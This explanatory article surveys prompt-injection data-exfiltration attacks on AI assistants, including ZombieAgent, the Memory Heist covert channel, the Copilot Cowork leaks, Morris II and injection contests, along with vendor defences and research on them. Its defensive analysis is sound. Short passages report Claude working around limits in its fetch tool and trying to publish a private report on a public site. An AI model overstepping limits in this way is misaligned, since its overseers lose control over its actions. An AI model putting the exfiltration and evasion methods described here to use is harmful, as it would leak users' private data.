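After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as it had received it, even when told to add parameters. This blocked the original attack, but *ZombieAgent* showed that an email could supply a set of complete addresses, and that ChatGPT's choice of which to open still leaked private data.

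ChatGPT could not open addresses that an attacker had placed in its memory, and a chat that had used a connected service such as Gmail could not then use memory. OpenAI had overlooked the reverse order, in which a chat read a planted memory first and the attacker's email second. The email was still an accepted source of addresses.

Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025, OpenAI fixed them on 16 December, and Radware (2026) announced them on 8 January. According to a news story from that month, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, the fix allowed ChatGPT to open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it.

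Later in January, OpenAI set out the general rule, called Safe Url, in a post and an accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. OpenAI reasons in the post that an address that already exists publicly, independently of any user's conversation, is much less likely to contain that user's private data.

OpenAI applies the rule in three steps:

1. A crawler, a program that visits public pages much as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data.
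2. When an agent is about to load a page or an image automatically, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it. If it isn't, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning before anything opens.

The rule works only if the index is independent. If the index also collected addresses from chats, an address written by a manipulated model could later count as public. The match has to be exact because the private data may be only a few characters at the end. The address of a news article passes, but the same address with an employee's name added doesn't.

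The warning tells the user that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation. It displays the address and lets the user copy or open it. Embrace The Red also describes an exception. As Rehberger understands it, an address that the user types into a chat counts as safe for the rest of that chat.

ChatGPT may open a page in the index whatever the site's reputation, even if the page belongs to an attacker, but the address can't contain anything the model has just read. OpenAI had good reason to stop relying on reputation. Tenable's *TRA-2025-06* showed that an earlier version of the check accepted the bing.com addresses that forward people from search results to other sites. This let through images from sites that ChatGPT would not have trusted directly. Anthropic made a cruder mistake in Claude Code. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* records that the fetch tool checked only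 whether a domain name began with a trusted one, so an outsider could have registered a longer name that passed. Anthropic has fixed this.

OpenAI promises only that the agent will not "quietly" leak user-specific data through the address itself. It doesn't promise that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in general. A page that passes the check can still contain an injection, and the model may obey it in ways that don't involve leaking data through the address. The word "quietly" also limits the promise, because a user who dismisses the warning can still send the data.

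Rehberger calls the rule a significant improvement, though not a complete solution, and welcomes OpenAI's decision to publish it. According to Embrace The Red, the remaining practical risk is that some OpenAI developers may not know about the rule or may not apply it. OpenAI's record with the iPhone app and the research agent supports this concern. OpenAI could reduce the risk by sending every product's requests through one shared program that applies the rule.

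### Anthropic's rule and the gap in July 2026

Anthropic released a fetch tool for developers in September 2025, and its Claude app has a similar one. The developer documentation, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, says that Claude may not construct addresses. As of June 2026, the tool could open an address only if it had already appeared in one of these places:

- a user message;
- a result from a tool that the developer's own software runs;
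- a result from an earlier web search or fetch.

Addresses that come out of programs Claude runs in its sandbox don't qualify. The tool also rejects any address longer than 250 characters.

Software enforces the rule, so it holds even when an injection has completely fooled the model. If planted text gets Claude to add the user's recent answers to an address, the tool refuses to fetch it because that address has never appeared in the conversation. Willison tested the Claude app and found the same restriction, which he described in a September 2025 note collected in his *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*. He considered the ban on addresses that Claude composes the most protective part of the design.

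He was less happy with the list of places an address may come from. Many applications paste emails or documents into what the software labels a user message, so an attacker's address inside one of them is treated the same as an address the user typed. Results from a developer's own tools can also contain strangers' text.

OpenAI's Safe Url requires an address in an email to be in the public index too, while Anthropic's rule only requires that the address reached the conversation by a permitted route. The advantage of Anthropic's rule is that it doesn't require a crawler, and Claude can open a page that went online a minute ago.

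The important gap was in the third item on the list. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) studied the ordinary Claude app, which keeps a summary of the user's recent conversations and adds it to every new one. Claude can also search the full history. Paul considered the memory system itself secure and examined what happened when Claude could also browse the web.

Claude was allowed to follow links on pages it had already fetched. An attacker who controlled a site could therefore supply permitted addresses and see which ones Claude opened. Paul's test site obtained his name, employer and home town this way, while the conversation looked innocuous. The site showed the planted text only to Claude, so a person checking the page in a browser would have found nothing wrong.

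dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post about the case, points out that Paul had never told Claude the home town. Claude inferred it from the name of a school hackathon. Someone who reads through their stored memories and deletes the sensitive facts could easily miss one like that.

Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links found in pages it had fetched. Anthropic paid no reward, saying it had already identified the problem internally. The tool had worked as documented. Anthropic's documentation had listed fetched pages as a permitted source of addresses since the release, and had warned of "residual risk". It advised developers worried about exfiltration to turn the tool off, limit the number of fetches or restrict it to known sites. This gave developers fair warning,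 but people using the Claude app would have had little reason to read the documentation.

Such rules also have to constrain the model when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes got around limits in its fetch tool, with minimal effect on the outside world.

The table compares the two rules after these repairs. The entries for Anthropic combine its June 2026 documentation with the change Willison describes.

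| Where the address comes from | OpenAI's Safe Url | Anthropic's fetch rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model composed it | Loads automatically only if it happens to match the index | Refused |
| The user typed it | Allowed for that chat, as Rehberger understands it | Allowed |
| An email or document contains it | Loads automatically only if it is in the index | Allowed if the text arrives in a user message or a result from the developer's tools |
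| A page the assistant has opened links to it | Loads automatically only if it is in the index | Refused since the repair, unless the address also came from a permitted source |
| A web search returned it | Loads automatically only if it is in the index | Allowed |

### How much a choice can reveal

In Radware's second attack, Paul's attack and CamoLeak, the model used only permitted addresses, and its choice of addresses revealed the data. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this remaining leak.

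The difficulty is much older than language models. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson published *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, about how to run a program on private data without letting it pass that data to anyone except the person who called it. Blocking the obvious routes, such as files and messages, isn't enough. In one of Lampson's examples, the program could hide information in the bill for its use, because its owner has to receive a copy. Lampson thought a strict format for the bill could cut the leak to perhaps tens of bits, but that eliminating it would be hard.

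A web request resembles that bill because the site has to receive it before the assistant can read the page. dyb describes Paul's attack as a covert channel, Lampson's term for a path that nobody intended for communication. Anthropic's tool was read-only in that it could only request pages, but requesting a page reveals to the site which page is wanted.

It is possible to put a ceiling on the leak. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Since one choice among N addresses reveals at most log₂N bits, the ceiling for k requests is

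k × log₂N bits.

With 1,024 permitted addresses, each request can carry at most 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits, so two requests could in principle be enough to send it. A page of 2,000 characters would take at least 200 requests. It holds roughly 2,000 bits, at about one bit per character, since most letters in English are easy to predict from those before them.

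An address that the model can write freely can carry far more information. At Anthropic's limit of 250 characters, with 64 possible characters in each position, one address could carry at most 1,500 bits, and a little less in practice because part of it has to name the site. Banning composed addresses therefore cuts the most that one request can leak by a factor of about 150 in this example.

That helps a lot against the leaking of whole documents, but much less against the leaking of short secrets. Whether a company intends to accept a takeover offer is one bit, so no rule that lets the assistant choose between two addresses can guarantee to protect it. dyb estimates that Paul's attack took about 30 requests and carried some 143 bits, enough for a name, an employer and a city.

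The formula also suggests that capping requests is more promising than limiting addresses. Halving the number of permitted addresses, N, takes only one bit off each request, whereas halving the number of requests halves the total. OpenAI would struggle to keep N small in any case, because a large website may already have thousands of pages in the index. Anthropic lets developers set a maximum number of fetches, but there is no default. A cap of five, with 1,024 addresses to choose from, would still allow up to 50 bits, which is more than a login code contains.

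Rehberger proposes two measures in Embrace The Red. OpenAI could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit sends no new request to the site, or it could stop the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. Both help most when few addresses are available. With 36 addresses and no repeats, a session could reveal at most about 140 bits if the site's operator can tell the order of the requests, and 36 bits if not. With several thousand addresses, a ban on repeats would hardly matter. Anthropic's tool already keeps copies of pages to save time, but the documentation says this may change, so it isn't a dependable security measure.

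These figures cover only the choice of address. An outsider can also learn something from when requests arrive, or from their absence. dyb suggests watching for unusual runs of requests to one site, but notes that ordinary reading of a long manual can look much the same.

dyb is pessimistic about repairs in general, arguing that vendors close one channel per disclosure while each new tool adds several more. I would put more weight on capacity than on the number of channels. A repair that leaves a channel open but reduces it from 1,500 bits per request to 10 has still made most thefts impractical.

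### What users give up

Both rules are strictest about pages that few people have visited, and those are sometimes the ones a user needs.

OpenAI's crawler can't have recorded an article published a few minutes ago, so a user asking about breaking news may get a warning or an answer from an older source. Claude can open the article if its search tool finds it or the user pastes the address.

Many services share private pages, such as a document or a parcel's tracking page, through an address containing a long random string, and that address should never be in a public index. A warning is reasonable for these pages, since anyone who obtains the address may be able to open them. But the user sees the same warning for a harmless page that the crawler hasn't reached.

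Pages that a search form generates are the hardest to accommodate. Suppose someone asks for trains from Leeds to York on Friday evening. Many travel sites put the stations, date and time into the address of the results page, and that exact address may never have appeared in public. The assistant would have to compose it from what the user said, which both rules are meant to prevent. Claude can open the results under Anthropic's rule only if it gets the address from a permitted source. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent has to try another site or the user has to approve the link. The car-search link for London raised the same problem.

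Anthropic's fix also makes many online manuals harder for Claude to read. Claude can still open a manual's contents page, but it can no longer follow the links to the chapters, so it has to find each chapter through a search or ask the user for the address. As a compromise, dyb proposes letting Claude follow links only on sites that the user has named in the conversation. This would require one extra confirmation and let Claude follow the links in most manuals again. It would not protect a user who had been persuaded to name the attacker's site.

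How much these rules matter depends on what the assistant is for. An assistant that summarises email rarely needs to open a web page, so its maker could leave out the fetch tool with little loss. A research agent spends most of its time opening pages, often obscure ones, and a limit of five requests would make it nearly useless.

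## Emails and messages the assistant writes

An assistant that can send email can write stolen data directly into a message instead of hiding it in a web address. Vendors therefore usually make the assistant ask the user before it sends anything. How much this protects users depends on which messages need approval and whether people read them before approving.

### A message to oneself that reached an outsider

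Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out longer office tasks, such as preparing a report and emailing it to colleagues. It uses Anthropic's Claude models but is a different product from Claude Cowork, and it runs in Microsoft's cloud with the employee's permissions. Microsoft's *Application card* calls the employee's approval Copilot Cowork's "primary safety mechanism". Before the agent sends an email, posts in Teams or changes a file, it should pause and show the employee a preview.

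In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that Cowork sent messages immediately, without approval, when the recipient was the employee using it, and that employees had no setting to change this. The exception probably seemed harmless. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* suggests a daily briefing at 9 a.m. as a recurring task, and few people would want to approve their own briefing every morning.

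In PromptArmor's demonstration, the employee had uploaded a skill, a file of instructions for a particular job, that came from the internet. Five of its 81 lines were planted instructions. When the employee asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork collected links that let anyone download the relevant files without signing in, then posted a recap to the employee in Teams. The recap contained outside images with the download links in their addresses. When the employee opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker.

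The approval rule was based only on who would receive the message. In effect, the attacker's server was a second recipient, but it didn't appear in any address field.

The download links also made the leak much larger than an image address would normally allow, because a short link can open a file of any size. Measuring a leak by the number of bits in the request therefore understates the loss when those bits give access to other data.

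The employee had little chance of noticing, because Cowork's activity log showed that it had used Teams but not what it had posted. The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, which is too few to give a precise success rate but enough to rule out a fluke. Claude Opus 4.7, the more capable model, searched more thoroughly and so leaked more documents than the model Cowork chose automatically. An employee could also schedule the weekly review to run unattended, in which case the leak would recur.

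PromptArmor described this as a design risk rather than a bug, since each part worked as intended, and published it to warn users. Its article mentions no reply from Microsoft. Microsoft's question-and-answer page describes approval for emails and Teams messages without mentioning the exception. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* tells users, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf," a rule that is hard to defend when the user had no chance to review the message.

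Microsoft did fix a separate flaw in the same product. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes how a program bundled with a skill got around Cowork's network isolation by using a file-syncing service that had internet access. Pressing the stop button did not end the attack. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed the fix on 19 August.

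For the leak through messages, PromptArmor recommends that administrators block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites. Cowork can then still answer questions from the files but can't get a download link. This is very disruptive, because employees can no longer download, print or sync those files, or open them in Word or Excel. Removing external images from the messages Cowork writes would be much less disruptive, since a weekly recap rarely needs them. Requiring approval for these messages would help only if the preview didn't load the images.

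Microsoft plans to restrict the data instead. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), a control due in January 2027 would keep files and emails already classified as sensitive out of Cowork's answers, with the same drawback for employees as Copilot's existing block on labelled files.

An assistant can also leak data by saving it to the user's own storage, if an attacker has access to that storage. Heil (2026), in *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions*, describes a conference demonstration in which an attacker had used phishing to get into an executive's OneDrive. The attacker altered a skill that summarised newsletters from the executive's private Gmail account. The skill still produced the summary, but it also saved personal details from the mailbox to a file in OneDrive. Saving a file there broke none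 of Cowork's rules. The attack took far more preparation than PromptArmor's, and the speaker said it had worked for about two months.

### Morris II and text that copies itself

A message can also carry planted instructions to the next assistant. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, March 2024) demonstrated this with Morris II, an attack in which text copied itself from one email assistant to another. It was named after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet in 1988.

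The assistants in the study stored incoming email and retrieved relevant messages when writing new ones. Once an assistant retrieved the planted message, the model wrote a reply that reproduced the planted text and leaked private details from the user's other emails to the recipient. If the recipient had a similar assistant, that assistant stored the planted text, and the process could start again.

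The researchers tested this in a closed laboratory system. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the updated study, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company whose emails became public. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports that each compromised assistant compromises 20 new ones within the first one to three days. At one success in five, that would take about 100 generated messages, so the speed depends heavily on how much email the assistants write.

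Nobody has observed Morris II spreading through public email, and it requires an application that automatically stores, retrieves and processes strangers' messages. Still, the study shows that checking recipients may not stop a worm, because it can spread through replies to people the user already corresponds with. Software could look for replies that reproduce long passages of incoming mail, but ordinary replies often quote earlier messages too.

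Two years later, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy demonstrated self-copying instructions in Microsoft Copilot, a widely used product. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) explains that hidden text in a Word document could make Copilot alter the figures in a report and copy that text into the finished file. Willison (2026) quotes Måløy's warning that the new file could then affect other documents, even without the attacker's original.

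Måløy reported the problem on 6 March 2026. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, an editing feature that Microsoft released in early April stopped the attack's original wording but not a reworded version. Microsoft tried again to fix it on 14 July, but the attack still worked when Måløy published two weeks later. The attack corrupts documents rather than stealing data. It also spreads when employees share files themselves, so a rule about what Copilot may send would not stop it.

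Agents that communicate with each other can spread an attack without a person sharing a file. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports an attack that spread through several agents in a production-scale system without human help.

### Replies that outsiders can read

Some of an assistant's output goes to places that an attacker can read anyway. Anyone can read a comment on a public GitHub project, and the reply to a support ticket goes to whoever opened the ticket.

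McHugh cites an attack called IdentityMesh, in which an agent posted the contents of private email as a public comment on a GitHub issue. The attack requires an agent with access to both the mailbox and GitHub, which a developer could have good reasons to grant.

Support tickets expose an assistant to strangers just as directly, because many companies automatically turn support emails into Jira tickets. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration in which the security company Zenity planted instructions in such a ticket. When a developer asked the coding tool Cursor to look at the ticket, it sometimes sent an access token from the developer's code to the attacker's website. Cursor called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to systems with trusted content. That advice is nearly impossible for a support desk to follow, because its job is to receive messages from strangers.

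In Zenity's demonstration, a web request carried the token out. An assistant that also answered tickets could leak the token without a web request, because its reply would go straight to the attacker who filed the ticket. Allowing replies only to people who had written first wouldn't prevent this.

An assistant can make private material public even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for instructions.

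That check now also covers whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before Claude sends anything to it. Sending a team's code to its private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may be a leak. Checking the content and destination together should interrupt most developers less than asking about every upload. It should also catch mistakes that a list of approved sites would miss, since GitHub hosts both public and private repositories.

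### How often people catch a dangerous request

Claude Code long relied on asking users to approve its commands. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to push back when there is something substantial to read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem with relying on approvals to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after many requests.

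Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that Anthropic built to replace the requests blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

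Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 that the classifier let through. This calculation may undervalue human review when it is rare, since a person who saw only a few requests a day might be more alert.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't protecting their own work, and a line of code is harder to judge than an email to an unfamiliar address. On the other hand, the commands in the experiment were plainly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make a leak look routine. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for email, but the decline over a session probably applies there too.

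Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with attacks designed to defeat it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, but in October 2026 it announced that automated checks would replace approval of each action by default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

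People also switch approval requests off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed them or told Claude to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals bypassed. Copilot Cowork has a "Don't ask again" option, though it lasts only for the current conversation. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) advises companies to forbid employees from using this option for sending email or posting in Teams. This keeps the approval requests in place, but Anthropic's results suggest that employees who get more requests will read each one less carefully.

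### Fixed recipients and unsent drafts

A company could instead let the assistant write only to a fixed list of recipients, a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. Like a list of approved websites, it suits predictable work, such as sending a weekly report to the same six managers. It is much less useful to a salesperson, who writes to new people every day and would have to keep adding them.

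Copilot Cowork also shows that a recipient list alone doesn't prevent leaks. The exempt messages went only to the employee and still leaked files. To prevent that, the software would also have to remove outside images and turn off link previews. The list would also need to be checked for group addresses that include outsiders.

Another option is to let the assistant write drafts but never send them. Cowork can already save drafts, according to Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*. This still depends on human review, but the user can read the draft in the mail program at a convenient time, alongside the rest of the conversation. Pressing "Send" on an email may also feel more like a decision than dismissing a request in the middle of another task. Anthropic's experiment did not cover drafts, so it is unclear whether people read them more carefully. Outside images are a danger here too, because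 opening the draft could load them before the user decides whether to send it.

Someone who writes ten careful emails a day still gets most of the benefit if the assistant only drafts them, since composing takes much longer than sending. At a support desk with hundreds of routine tickets, an employee would have to open every reply and would probably soon be sending them unread. The desk could let the assistant send replies automatically if the assistant had access only to public help pages and the customer's own ticket. It could then answer questions about opening hours without supervision, but an employee would have to handle questions about invoices.

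## Experiments on protecting what the assistant reads

Input-side defence is appealing because, if it worked perfectly, it would stop planted instructions from influencing the assistant. Attackers then could not exploit its links, images or emails, and nobody would need to restrict those features for that reason.

### Harm without exfiltration

Planted text can also do damage when no data leaves the company, most easily by changing the answer itself. The hidden instructions in Barracuda's invoice email altered a summary that only the employee would read, and Håkon Måløy's document made Copilot change the figures in a report. An output-side defence can do little about this, because the assistant is supposed to give its user an answer, and software that checks where data is going can't detect a false figure.

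An assistant that can act on the user's behalf can do other kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack, found in the company's own testing, on the agent in its Atlas web browser. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. No private data reached an outsider, and a list of approved recipients would probably have included the chief executive.

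Limits on an assistant's actions still help. The user could have stopped the letter if the agent had asked for approval, and software can keep an assistant from deleting files. But these limits don't protect someone who believes a false summary. To prevent that, a filter has to remove the planted text before the model reads it, or the model has to ignore it.

### Classifiers, markers and training

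A developer can screen each message with a classifier trained on known attacks, as Copilot does, or with a general-purpose language model, which is slower and more expensive. TaskTracker, a research tool, compares the assistant's internal activity before and after it reads outside text to detect signs that its task has changed.

Marking outside text, as Microsoft's Spotlighting does, leaves that text in place. Prompt Sandwiching, a related technique, repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on its task.

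Developers can also train the model to give the user's request priority over anything in a retrieved document. For Atlas, OpenAI trained a language model to act as an automated attacker and find injections that work. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacker revises its attempt several times. It also has access to the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that succeeded. Some of these attacks unfolded over tens or even hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that human testers had not found.

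OpenAI reports that the model itself refuses most known attempts to steal data from ChatGPT. This is the best argument for training and strong evidence that it prevents many leaks, but OpenAI can't count successful attacks that nobody noticed, and many of the known attempts may have been crude.

The email that OpenAI published, which worked half the time, was better made. The user's broad request to check every source about a new employee also made it easier for planted text to pass as part of the task. According to OpenAI, classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch attacks this well developed.

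### LLMail-Inject: a contest on an email assistant

Microsoft researchers and their collaborators tested all three kinds of defence in a public contest. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts to manipulate a simulated email assistant (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*).

Each participant wrote an email meant to make the assistant send a message to a given address. At the easiest level, the assistant summarised two emails, one of them the attacker's. At harder levels, the user asked about a topic, so the attack could work only if the assistant's search retrieved the attacker's email. The hardest level also required the attacker to steal a profit forecast from another email. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which stages each attempt had passed, but could not see the assistant's answers. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

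Fewer than 1% of the roughly 371,000 attempts in the first phase succeeded completely. The search retrieved about 362,000 of the emails, and about 180,000 of those got past detection. Only 7,200 of the undetected emails made the assistant use its email tool, and about 3,000 produced exactly the right message.

Evading the detectors often made an attack less effective. Of the emails the detectors caught, about 19% would have made the assistant use its email tool, compared with 4% of those they missed. An attacker who rewords an instruction to look harmless risks making it too vague for the assistant to follow. This is an advantage of combining a detector with a model that resists injection, because the attacker has to get past both with the same text.

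The success rate looks less reassuring given how many teams eventually got through. The second column of the table covers the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models in the contest. The third averages over all levels, and the last shows how many of the first phase's successful attacks each detector caught when the researchers later ran it on them.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before a team's first success | Working attacks caught |
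|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60–68% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not given | Not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76–95% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All combined | 17% | Not given | 99.8% (detectors only) |

The text classifier, a Microsoft production system, was the weakest of the detectors. This is consistent with four published attacks on Copilot in which planted emails got past Microsoft's classifier. Getting past the judge took nearly six times as many attempts, which matters if a vendor can notice and block a sender after the first few. Even so, about one team in six beat all the defences combined.

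The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase, in which nobody beat the full combination of defences on GPT-4o-mini. This was the best result for input-side defence in the contest, but the second phase had about a quarter as many attempts and left out the two harder levels. The organisers also changed several defences at once, so they can't tell which change helped most.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest against models that had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini, 23% against GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high, and 32% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection. On earlier tests, Meta SecAlign had failed less than 5% of the time and GPT-5 at most 0.2%. Those tests used a few hundred attacks built from templates, whereas many of the contest emails read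 like ordinary office correspondence.

Newer models resisted fresh attacks better. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 500 injections based on techniques from the contest, and 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini but only 2% on GPT-5.2. They did not refine the attacks after failures, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

They also adapted the contest's attacks to two other goals and tested them on GPT-4o. Attacks that told the assistant to upload a file to an outside server succeeded 28% of the time. Attacks that told it to delete calendar entries succeeded 45% of the time, and blocking every route for sending data out would not have prevented those deletions.

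### When attackers adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that most published tests of these defences are too easy because researchers try a fixed list of old attacks, whereas a real attacker who fails will change the attack. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods that adjusted the attack after each failure. Two of the 12 mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model, and the rest deal at least partly with prompt injection.

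In the automated attacks, a program proposed a wording, measured how well it worked and used the result to write the next one. The team also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

Against a fixed list of attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching kept the attack success rate as low as 1%, but the adaptive attacks raised it above 95% for both. For Meta SecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four classifiers let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. On a selection of scenarios where the team compared automated search with human participants, the search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants collectively solved every scenario.

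These attackers had advantages a criminal may lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power and gave the attacking program each classifier's confidence scores, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much work it would take. Someone emailing a company's assistant usually gets no such feedback. But an attacker can often buy the same product and practise on their own account, much as Cato's researchers used AI agents to study Copilot's refusals. The human participants also succeeded with only limited feedback.

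Nasr and colleagues report that adding more classifiers did not solve the problem, whereas stacking defences helped considerably in LLMail-Inject. The two findings are compatible because each extra layer makes the attacker work harder, and Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers the means to keep trying. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which may well be most of the attacks a company receives.

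TaskTracker's good results in the contest may not last either. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which attackers evaded detectors of this type, and a separate test in which they got past all eight injection defences.

### Why markers don't hold

Developers already label every piece of text in a model's context window as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer a possible explanation for why these labels don't prevent injection. Their experiments suggest that a model infers a text's source mostly from its style, even when the style doesn't match the label.

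To measure this, the researchers put identical passages under different labels and trained a simple program to recognise each label's effect on the model's internal activity. They then applied the program to a normal conversation with an open model. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning had an average score of 85% as reasoning, and the score was still 85% when the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as coming from the user.

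The same measure predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% among the texts the model confused least with a trusted source to 70% among those it confused most. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewrote planted text to keep its argument but remove the imitated style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This makes it more likely that the style itself causes the failures.

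Ye and colleagues conclude that today's training mostly teaches models to recognise familiar attacks, which would explain why Meta SecAlign did well on old tests and badly on new ones. If they are right, a better marker won't be enough, because an attacker can choose the style of an email while the developer controls only the label.

### The Framing Gap: one leak in different words

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how much the wording of a single request matters. They gave an agent a secret and told it not to send it anywhere except one trusted site. They then asked the agent to summarise a web page containing planted instructions. The secret was fake and the tools only recorded what the agent tried to do, so nothing leaked.

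GPT-4o resisted all ten kinds of openly worded attack. When Rahman and Kim presented the same leak as a routine technical step, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials overall and in every trial with some wordings. This disguise made five of the six models they tested much more likely to leak. For one type of disguise, they estimate that an attacker who tried three wordings would succeed about 96% of the time.

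Inventing a new disguise was much harder. Thirteen new disguises failed in all 130 trials, although some of the same ideas worked when the researchers added them to a page that had already succeeded. A working attack is therefore useful to other attackers, who can easily adapt it.

The next table shows which defences closed the gap. The rates are for the disguised attacks, except in the last row, where the attacks also encoded the secret in ways the filter's designers had not anticipated.

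| Defence | Model | Leaks without it | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to send the secret "in any form" | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 0% |
| Instruction naming only specific forbidden actions | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| Separate channel for outside text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 38.8% |
| SecAlign training | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 32.5% |
| Planning and reading kept apart | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |
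| Allow-list of destinations | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |
| Filter that looks for the secret in outgoing data | GPT-4o | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Separate channels and SecAlign did not close the gap, though they may not have widened it. GPT-4o leaked in 51 of 160 trials in one run and 64 of 160 in an identical run, so moderate differences between rows may be chance. SecAlign stopped the simple injection its designers built it to stop in all 20 trials, but it failed when the attack no longer resembled an injection.

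Telling the assistant not to send the secret "in any form" worked every time and had no downside, but when the words "in any form" were removed, the secret could leak again. Few developers would want to rely on a defence that sensitive to phrasing.

The allow-list and separating planning from reading (a simplified version of a design called CaMeL) both reached zero because neither depends on recognising an attack. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that these zeros follow from the design of the test. The allow-list permitted a single site that no attacker could use, while the lists at Salesforce, Superhuman and Anthropic permitted sites where an attacker could collect the data. The experiment therefore supports restricting destinations, but it makes the task look easier than it is. It also counts against one output-side defence, the filter that searched outgoing data, which failed whenever the secret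 left in a form it didn't recognise.

A separate detector produced the best input-side result. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o-mini only whether a page contained instructions to disclose a secret, and it flagged all 80 disguised attacks with no false alarms on clean pages. The same disguises had worked against a stronger model that was performing another task. However, the detector's instructions listed the kinds of behaviour to look for, and nobody tried to adapt the attacks to evade it. Rahman and Kim call its score an upper bound.

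They also tried the disguised attacks on ChatGPT, where all 48 valid trials failed, although the same attacks had succeeded up to 100% of the time against the model through OpenAI's API. Evidently something in the product adds protection, perhaps a classifier, a different model or stricter instructions, but an outsider can't tell which. With 48 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 7.4%.

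The study used small or fairly old models, and each agent took only one step, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. The difference between defences that have to recognise an attack and those that don't is likely to persist in newer models.

### Results for newer models

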